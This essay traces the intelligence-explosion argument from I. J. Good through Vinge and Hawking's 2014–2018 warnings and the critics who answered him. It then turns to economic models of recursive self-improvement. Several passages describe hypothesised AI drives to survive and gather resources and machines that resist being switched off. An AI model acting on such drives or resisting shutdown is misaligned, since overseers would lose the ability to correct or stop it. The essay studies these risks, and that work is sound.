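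Historians have tied these attitudes to politics. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. She found several conflicting pictures of the future and traced them to post-war liberal ideas about how history gets made. In some, free individuals remake themselves or markets organize knowledge. Another relies on adding up everyone's interests over the long term, which resembles Bostrom's argument. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* likewise treats efforts to reduce existential risk as one strand of transhumanism, alongside the movement's utopian hopes. This helps explain why people who had shared a mailing list drew such different conclusions.

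### Had they read Good?

lukeprog is the online name of Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline. A reader asked why anyone should care who had the ideas first. He answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach such conclusions independently. That does matter for the evidence. If five people reason their way to the same result separately, they offer more support for it than one person and four who copied him, though all five may still share a mistaken assumption.

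Later writers repeated Good's wording. Clarke quoted him in 1968. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", softening the "depends" in Good's opening sentence to "may depend". Lukasiewicz added, nineteen years before Vinge's NASA talk, that merely intelligent people were unlikely to predict what such a device would do. Vinge quoted Good in 1993, and Kurzweil also gave him priority, according to *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023).

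The ideas are harder to trace. Solomonoff cited four works in 1985, none of them by Good, and his mechanism was different enough that he may well have found it alone. But these people moved in a small circle. One of the works he cited was a forthcoming book by Minsky, who had been at the same 1956 summer meeting on AI at Dartmouth College and who wrote an afterword to Vinge's story "True Names" in 1984. The published extract from Vinge's *Omni* piece does not mention Good. Yet in 1993 Vinge recalled hearing in the 1960s of Good's rule to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, and he asked readers to help him find where Good had written it. He had evidently picked up some of Good's thinking by word of mouth, so his singularity of 1982 was probably not wholly independent. The Extropians' conversations would be useful evidence of how the ideas reached the next generation,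 but the list's early archive is private.

Muehlhauser's view that the ideas grew in many minds therefore seems right, although the name and standard wording of the argument come from Good, mostly from a single paragraph. Later writers repeated that paragraph but left out much of the rest. Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", which is fair to the 1965 paper, but Good had named human extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. Vinge's list of thirty sources has nine works of fiction and nothing by Turing or Wiener. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of AI, called Vinge the first person to recognise the existential risk and cited nothing on the intelligence explosion between Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993. People now write "superintelligence" where Good wrote "ultraintelligence", as *Humanity in the Age of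 AI* (2025) notes.

Good's 1970 paper on the social effects of computers argued that switching off the power might not work. The paper was briefly famous because in it he let slip details of his secret wartime work with Turing. Apparently no article cited its ideas about superintelligence until Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon did in 2012. Good had also proposed in the paper that somebody start an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, which was twenty years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

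## Hawking and the public warnings of 2014 to 2018

Arthur C. Clarke presented Good's argument to a mass audience in 1968, but for decades it circulated mostly among people who already cared about it. Stephen Hawking brought it to a much larger audience in 2014. That spring, he and three other scientists published an article that mentioned Good, and in December he gave the BBC a one-sentence warning that news outlets repeated as far away as New Zealand. Since at least 1998, he had been talking about machines that design better machines.

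### Eighteen years against eighteen months

In *Science in the Next Millennium*, a lecture at the White House in March 1998, Hawking said that the computers of the day were less complex than an earthworm's brain. But he reasoned that if complicated molecules could make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits could make computers intelligent, and that such computers could "presumably design computers that have even greater complexity and intelligence". This is the central step of Good's argument, though Good wrote "unquestionably" rather than "presumably". Hawking did not sound alarmed. He was explaining why he didn't believe in *Star Trek*'s picture of a future where people are much the same centuries from now. He expected people to redesign their own DNA as well.

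Three years later, the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super-race were more likely to succeed mankind. The interview ran alongside an introduction to his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, according to IT World Canada's *Stephen Hawking*. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, reported on 2 September, the day before publication, that Hawking wanted people to "follow this road" of genetic engineering because computers might otherwise "take over the world".

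Those were not quite Hawking's words, because they had been translated from English into German and back. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published the original answer after KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for it. Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, printed the same answer in the *Daily Telegraph* on 17 October. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change in the genetic code, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over". He called it urgent to connect computers directly to the brain, so that they would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

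Hawking's two figures imply that computers, doubling in power every 18 months, would become 2¹², or 4,096, times more powerful in the 18 years it takes one generation of engineered children to grow up. Kurzweil had objected to the garbled version for this reason, calling genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". But speed and memory are not intelligence, and a program that adds up a company's wages can still do nothing else when it runs 4,096 times faster. Hawking's answer also has engineers, rather than the machines themselves, improving the computers. So in 2001 he warned that machines might surpass people and take control, but he did not describe an intelligence explosion.

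### Two statements in 2014

The joint article came out in April 2014 with the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superhuman machine. A blog had copied the Huffington Post version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by 22 April. *The Independent* published the article with small changes on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The April version described dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction as "potentially our worst mistake ever", which became the worst "in history" in May. *The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, so no particular sentence can safely be credited to him.

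Hawking and his co-authors said that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They credited "Irving Good" with realising in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, and Vinge with the word "singularity". They called such an explosive transition possible but not certain. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". They separated Good's claim about self-improvement from the claim about control more clearly than Good did in his own paragraph.

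The article ended by complaining that people were treating AI roughly as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and had simply been told to call when they got here. Hardly anyone, it said, studied the dangers outside four small non-profit institutes. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to one of these, its own Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark had co-founded another. The field really was tiny, but the people asking for more research had ties to those who would do it.

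In late 2014, Hawking, who had lost his speech to a form of motor neurone disease, was trying out a new communication system from Intel. It included software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December, reports that a question about this system prompted his most famous warning about AI: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

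Hawking's warning was about "full" artificial intelligence. He said in the same interview that the primitive forms of AI developed so far, one of which he was using to speak, had been very useful. He feared AI that could match or surpass people, which would take off without human help and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". People, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) omits the word "full" and says the redesign would begin "once humans develop artificial intelligence". Read alone, that version attributes a false claim to Hawking, because people had already developed AI and it had not taken off.

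He also spoke more firmly about an intelligence explosion than about extinction. He said the human race "could" end, but that the machine "would" take off and people "would" be superseded. The joint article had called the explosion only possible.

### A letter that almost anyone could sign

In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation Tegmark had co-founded. It followed a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) is dated 11 January and counts more than 70 signatories. (The institute's own page now gives 28 October 2015 as the date of publication, but Elon Musk was already giving money in response to the letter in January.)

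The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", says that they "must do what we want them to do", and suggests work in economics, law, philosophy and computer security as well as in AI itself. Its strongest term for the dangers is "potential pitfalls". The letter mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor human extinction, so a reader could sign it without believing that machines would ever surpass people.

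Many AI researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks had brought about the recent progress, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. These specialists thought safety research was worthwhile, but they did not necessarily share Hawking's fear. LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of such fears.

### Ants, snails and Einstein's parents

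Hawking gave his fullest answers on the discussion site Reddit. According to *Science AMA Series*, users posted questions on 27 July 2015, Hawking chose which to answer, and his replies appeared in October. Tegmark (2015) collected the replies about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

A teacher complained that the media presented Hawking as believing in "evil AI", when the real danger was software ruthlessly pursuing a goal that people had written. Hawking agreed, replying that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, which would be bad for people if those goals did not match their own. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, he said, but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

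Another user doubted that a creature could be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking pointed out that people are cleverer than their ape-like ancestors and that "Einstein was smarter than his parents". The Einstein example shows that greater intelligence can come from lesser intelligence without anyone understanding how, which is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. It doesn't show that a designer can build something cleverer than itself, because Einstein's parents did not design him.

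The same user asked where people should draw the line. Hawking put it at the point where an AI becomes better than people at designing AI and can improve itself without human help. The result might be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Like Minsky, he did not think the machine had to surpass people at everything.

A biologist then questioned whether a machine would want anything in particular. Living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, and nobody has selected machines in that way. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a very intelligent machine would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal, because both would help it succeed. A machine told to prove theorems, for example,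 can prove more if it stays switched on and has more computers. The drives to survive and gather resources are subsidiary intentions in the sense of Samuel's reply to Wiener, though few programmers would choose them.

### What was Hawking's own

Together, these statements make one argument. Brains are made of matter, and no law of physics prevents other arrangements of matter from thinking better. A machine better than people at designing AI can improve itself faster than evolution can improve people. Such a machine will be very good at achieving its goals, so people are in trouble if those goals differ from their own.

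A physicist's opinion counts for most on the first step. Like Turing, Hawking treated the brain as a sort of machine, and he gave several versions of the point. In a speech in Cambridge on 19 October 2016, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory equal human intelligence and exceed it. His premise implies that computers could equal human intelligence, but the claim that they could exceed it needs another premise, such as that engineers can make a computer bigger or faster and cannot easily do this to a brain.

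The joint article went too far when it said that there were "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". Physics does limit computation, since signals cannot travel faster than light and chips have to get rid of heat. The argument depends only on those limits being well above the human brain. Something can also be hard to build even if no physical law forbids it. No law forbids sending people to the nearest star, but Hawking himself considered this utterly impractical with current technology.

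The second step comes from Good, whom the 2014 article credits. The comparison with evolution is most clearly Hawking's, since he had used it in 2001, before he had any co-authors on the subject. It is also a weak part of the argument. In his 1998 lecture he said that human DNA had not changed significantly in ten thousand years, while people went from stone tools to computers. People compete mainly through what they learn and build, and both can change quickly. A better version would rest on the advantages Turing attributed to machines in 1951, that they do not die and can learn from one another.

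The third step continues Wiener's line of thought, though Hawking did not name him. The open letter's statement that machines must do what people want is a blander version of Wiener's demand that a machine's purpose be the one people really desire. The claim that a designed machine could have any goal matches Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell's influence is harder to trace, but he co-wrote the 2014 article, was a leading signatory of the letter, and had long worked on machines as agents that pursue goals. The idea of a drive to survive comes from Omohundro.

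Hawking was not consistent about the danger. A year after telling Reddit users to think about competence and not malice, he said in Cambridge that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. This later description is closer to Wiener's clever slave than to the obedient broom of the sorcerer's apprentice. The two accounts are consistent if "a will of its own" means only the drives that Omohundro described, but listeners were unlikely to infer that, and some critics understandably thought he was worried about evil robots.

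### The hopes, and the posthumous book

Hawking nearly always stated both his hopes and his fears, though newspapers quoted the fears more often. The 2014 article placed the end of war, disease and poverty at the top of anyone's list of what AI might help to achieve. In his later Cambridge speech, he dropped war from the list and added that the new technology might undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature. He told Reddit users that everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that the trend so far was towards greater inequality.

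Hawking usually summed up by saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to people, and that nobody yet knew which. When I. J. Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine, he had been just as unsure whether it would be positive or negative. Hawking's summary is a good slogan for research, but it leaves out the possibility that AI will be very useful and moderately harmful, as most large technologies have been.

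*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out on 16 October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (De Haldevang, 2018) presented the book as his last writing, which is only partly right. According to the publisher's note, Hawking kept an enormous archive of his replies to big questions. The chapter on AI draws heavily on the 2014 article, the BBC interview, the open letter, the Reddit answers and the Cambridge speech, often word for word. Another chapter repeats the 1998 passage about computers designing better computers. The book is therefore more a collection of his earlier statements than a final position.

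The book draws on Hawking's earlier statements but is not always consistent with them. The 2014 article said that AI might bring the economy "great wealth and great dislocation", while the book promises "great prosperity and equality", although Hawking had told Reddit users that technology was driving inequality up. The book also says that people will need to give computers the right goals when the intelligence explosion happens. By the standard of his Reddit answers that would be far too late, since he wanted research to start at once and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The chapter ends by returning to his earlier advice that people learned to handle fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but should aim to get strong AI right the first time.

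The book's only answer to whether people could simply pull the plug is a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God. The computer answers, "There is now," and fuses the plug.

In the book, Hawking writes warmly about the benefits of AI. He mentions research into AI that could help people with spinal injuries move again, and he looks forward to connecting brains to computers, as he had in 2001. He had depended on a computer for his voice for decades. In the last chapter, he names using AI positively and settling other planets as the two options for humanity's future.

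### Carpenter, Ng and the Luddite Award

The first critic, Rollo Carpenter, appeared in the same BBC report. He had created Cleverbot, a program that learns from its past conversations. He thought that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems. He expected full AI within the next few decades, but he admitted that nobody could know what would follow, and that people might be "infinitely helped by it, or ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed".

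Hawking and Carpenter were closer than the report made them look. They agreed about what might happen, but Carpenter was more optimistic. His sentence about being helped, sidelined or destroyed appears almost unchanged in the 2018 book as Hawking's own. Elsewhere, without naming Carpenter, the book mentions people who believe that humans can stay in command for "a decently long time", and Hawking replies that he is "not so sure".

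Andrew Ng disagreed more deeply. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him making the same comparison about killer robots. He saw a nearer danger in machines taking people's jobs, and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was being used to cover up this more serious problem.

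The joke has a good argument behind it. Almost all the economic value of AI at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Labelling photographs well does not make a program able to redesign itself. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" from such work to the machines people feared. If nobody knows what those machines will be like, research into controlling them may be wasted, just as someone planning housing on Mars before the first landing would probably plan the wrong houses.

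Hawking had already answered part of Ng's objection. He was not worried about evil machines, and his argument did not depend on sentience, which Ng thought might take hundreds or thousands of years to develop. On Reddit, Hawking said that AI researchers disagreed about how long human-level AI would take, and that learning to make it safe might take decades. If human-level AI is sixty years away and the safety research takes thirty, the research can wait thirty years, and Ng is right that it need not start today. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives within thirty years, there is the same chance that research started now would have to be rushed.

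Ng's comparison does expose a weakness in Hawking's alien story. The aliens' message says they will arrive in a few decades, so everyone knows that they are coming and roughly when. Hawking told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know this about AI. People would prepare less if the message said only that aliens might come someday, though they probably wouldn't ignore it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought the warnings did harm. Its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who broke textile machines, is for people who hold back innovation. In December 2015 ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. A second nomination, for seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, also included Hawking. The "alarmists" won after a month of public voting. ITIF (2016) argued that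 they distracted people from the enormous benefits of AI, and that panic could discourage governments and companies from investing in it.

Delay does cause harm. If AI would cure a disease ten years sooner, a scare that holds it back by ten years kills the people the cure would have saved. But the award's targets were odd, because Musk had just paid for AI research and the open letter had asked for more of it. Bolton (2016) reported in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the foundation admitted neither man was really a Luddite. Nor did investment fall as feared. Hawking said in 2016 that "enormous levels of investment" were pouring into AI, and the money kept growing after that.

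Many of these critics complained that Hawking was speaking outside his field. Splinter described him and Musk as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", and this was fair. Knowing about black holes doesn't help anyone judge how quickly a program could improve its own design, which is where the argument most needs evidence. Hawking relied on other people for that part and gave no new reason to believe it. But Russell, who wrote the 2014 article with him, was a co-author of the standard AI textbook. The open letter was printed in *AI Magazine* in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), and all ten people named at its head worked on AI. The complaint is a good reason not to count Hawking's fame as evidence, but it doesn't weaken an argument that some AI researchers also made.

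### Did the warnings change anything?

Hawking thought his warning had been heeded, though the people who listened had largely been saying the same thing already. When he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in 2016, he recalled that he and a few others had called for more research two years earlier, and said, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" The centre had a grant of £10 million, according to the University of Cambridge (2016), and brought together researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Cambridge had set up its existential-risk centre before Hawking's article appeared, and he was already one of its advisers.

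On 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter came out, Musk gave $10 million in grants for the research it had called for, Stop Killer Robots reported. This was a large sum for a field that had consisted mostly of a few non-profit institutes. But Musk had attended the conference behind the letter, and he had called AI "our biggest existential threat" before Hawking spoke to the BBC, so Hawking deserves little credit for persuading him.

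The letter had about 70 signatures in January, nearly 7,000 by the time *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* went to press in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year, and eventually more than 11,000. Because the letter was so mild, the signatures are better evidence that AI safety had become respectable than that people expected an intelligence explosion. ITIF's vote is even weaker evidence. It shows that the warnings had become well known enough to annoy people, but the voters were self-selected, so they were not a fair sample of the public.

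Hawking's fame probably mattered most because it drew attention to the subject. His one sentence got more coverage than three days of work by a specialist would have. *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, in The Conversation, welcomed the question because someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised it. Scientific American grouped Hawking with Musk and Bill Gates, who also said he was concerned, and traced all three warnings to Tegmark's initiative. That origin fits the open letter better than the BBC interview, where Hawking was answering a question about his speech system. Still, it suggests that the three warnings were less independent than they appear.

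### From a physicist to the people building the machines

After Hawking's death, the warning came from people inside the AI field. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. The signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

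These signatories knew the technology as well as anyone, so the complaint about Hawking's expertise does not apply to them. The company heads, however, stood to gain from the warning, because saying that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity also advertises its power. That suspicion applies less to Hinton, who had given up his job before he spoke.

The demands also became stronger. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had asked for research, but its *Statement on Superintelligence* of autumn 2025, which more than 134,000 people have signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Company heads did not go that far, but in September 2026 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk, who had both signed the mild 2015 letter, backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development.

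## Does machine self-improvement speed up or run down?

Hawking expected a machine that could redesign itself to do so at an ever increasing rate. Good had expected the same, but never explained why the rate should increase. Each improvement can make the machine a better designer, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, and the next may be harder to find. Progress speeds up if the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, but slows down if the difficulty grows faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point to this gap in Good's argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They write that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of something else slows research.

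### The premise Good left out

In 2010 Chalmers set out Good's argument as three premises:

- People will build a machine as intelligent as they are.
- If they do, a machine more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
- If that happens, a far more intelligent machine will follow soon after, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

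To support the last step, Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Good's premises allowed for a series of machines whose gains keep shrinking, but the proportionality thesis rules this out.

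But the thesis omits how long each generation takes. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. That is 146 years if each takes two years to design, or about 17 months if each takes a week. In either case, capability grows at a steady compound rate, like money in a savings account. That rate rises only if the percentage gains get bigger or the generations get shorter.

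Chalmers supported his thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy ideas had yet to be found, so his success is little evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. The first objection is more serious, because Chalmers needs the proportion to hold at every step, including the late ones.

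### Yudkowsky and the Chicago pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the problem as one of investment. A machine can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking. These gains let it think better, and it can use that improvement to make further gains. Yudkowsky called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Like Turing in 1950, he compared this with a nuclear reactor, but he used figures from a real one. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi started the first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, a number physicists call k. The reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the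 breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used k to distinguish three views of self-improvement and gave an argument for each.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement in performance. Suppose 1,000 units of thinking produce a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units raises the total gain to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

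If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which machines would gradually join the world economy and raise its growth rate. That economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown at a fairly steady rate for decades. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an explosion. People have never been able to use the gains from science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could make equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky added that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern people did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it, so more intelligence does not seem to be exponentially harder to produce.

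The argument from evolution, like Good's argument about the lizard and the baby, relies on the time evolution took, which is a poor guide to how hard something is to engineer. The argument about brains is better because it explains why human history, in which discoveries piled up while brains stayed much the same, may be a bad guide to machines. But it shows only that machines have an extra way to improve, not how much they would gain from it. Yudkowsky called the size of the returns an open problem.

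### One formula, two outcomes

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine machine researchers that each write one paper a month on making AI software more efficient. After enough papers, the same computers can run twice as many of these researchers.

Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the next 18. One machine needs 2 months for the first doubling, two machines need 3 months for the second, and four machines need 4.5 months for the third, so progress is running down. Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and at this rate of increase the total would never exceed 8 months, however many doublings followed. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress runs down only if each doubling takes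 more than twice as many papers as the last.

Economists have a formula for this, adapted from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

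When machines do all the research, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

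| β | Next three doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.54 | 4.7 years | All the doublings together take 5.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | Steady growth |
| 1.3 | 1.23, 1.52, 1.87 | 30 years | Growth gets slower and slower but never stops |

With β at 0.7, the model implies infinitely good software after 5.3 years. Solomonoff's equations, which in effect set β at zero, led to a similar infinity. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed stock of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, so the returns must eventually fall to nothing. The formula can therefore describe only the start of an explosion.

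Self-improvement can produce large gains even while it is slowing down. If β is 1.3 and the first doubling takes a year, software becomes about a thousand times better in 30 years. If the first doubling takes a month, the same improvement takes two and a half years.

Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research and write it as r. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the table, r is 1.43 in the top row and 0.77 in the bottom row.

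### The fish in the pond

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that machines may become about as intelligent as people, but doubts that their self-improvement would then speed up. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive. He argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who is working on them.

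This is a strong reason to believe that β is above zero, but the debate is about whether r is above 1, and on that the history of chips points the other way. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To keep this up, the industry needed eighteen times as much research, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore bought about five doublings of capacity. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for computer hardware, of about 5 and 7. If chips had done this research themselves, and their contribution had grown with their capacity, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. (They could not have done all of it, since much of the money went on equipment and experiments.)

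The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes much the same debate among economists. Some see the sharp fall in research productivity as a basic fact about growth that undercuts forecasts of an explosion. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough.

Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he asks how long fast growth would last. A superhuman machine of the kind Chalmers described is many doublings away, so r has to stay high for a long time. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 a well-known model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and demographers expect it to level off. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes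 infinite at 18. Bostrom argued that software could improve rapidly in several ways, for instance by learning from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to expect a long series of such gains.

Eth and Davidson reply that AI can probably improve well beyond the human level. By their estimate, a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶ in training. If a brain can learn what it does with about a hundredth of the computing, better software should be able to get much more out of existing machines. The figure for the brain is very rough, however, and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

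Thorstad also argues that more computing power adds disappointingly little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has led at best to steady gains in performance. The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points against them, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as many, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody can infer intelligence from a transistor count, and anyone who uses the formula has to say what A measures.

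### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, whom MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) introduces as the inventor of the deep-learning tool Keras, thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet says that intelligence is always tied to a situation. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. Most of what makes people intelligent is stored in their civilisation, and at present their environment holds them back, not their brains. Improving the brain alone would therefore do little for the whole system.

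Mind Matters (2018) reports that he also appeals to experience, pointing out that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

That is true of brains working alone, but no single brain has built an airliner from scratch either. People build complicated things together, over generations, and there is no obvious reason machines could not do the same. They could also learn from the records of human civilisation, as today's language models do. So the fact that no lone genius has managed it is weak evidence about what a large group of machines could do.

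Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. The formula assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Suppose instead that the environment limits how much better software adds to research effort, so that R grows only as A^φ, with φ less than 1. Progress then speeds up only if λ × φ is greater than β. If λ is 1, β is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, whereas progress would speed up if φ were 1.

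But φ could also be greater than 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual formula assumes enough poor researchers can match any good one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quality matters that much, a small improvement in ability could be worth more than many extra copies. Chollet's objection therefore shows that research effort may fall behind software, but not that it must.

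### Thinking is cheap, experiments are not

The most practical objection is that research takes more than thinking. If a project takes nine weeks of thought and one week to run an experiment, a machine that thinks instantly still needs the week. The project can go at most ten times faster, however clever the machine gets.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a spurt of growth that looks like an explosion and then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a perfect improvement would save no more than half the total computing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

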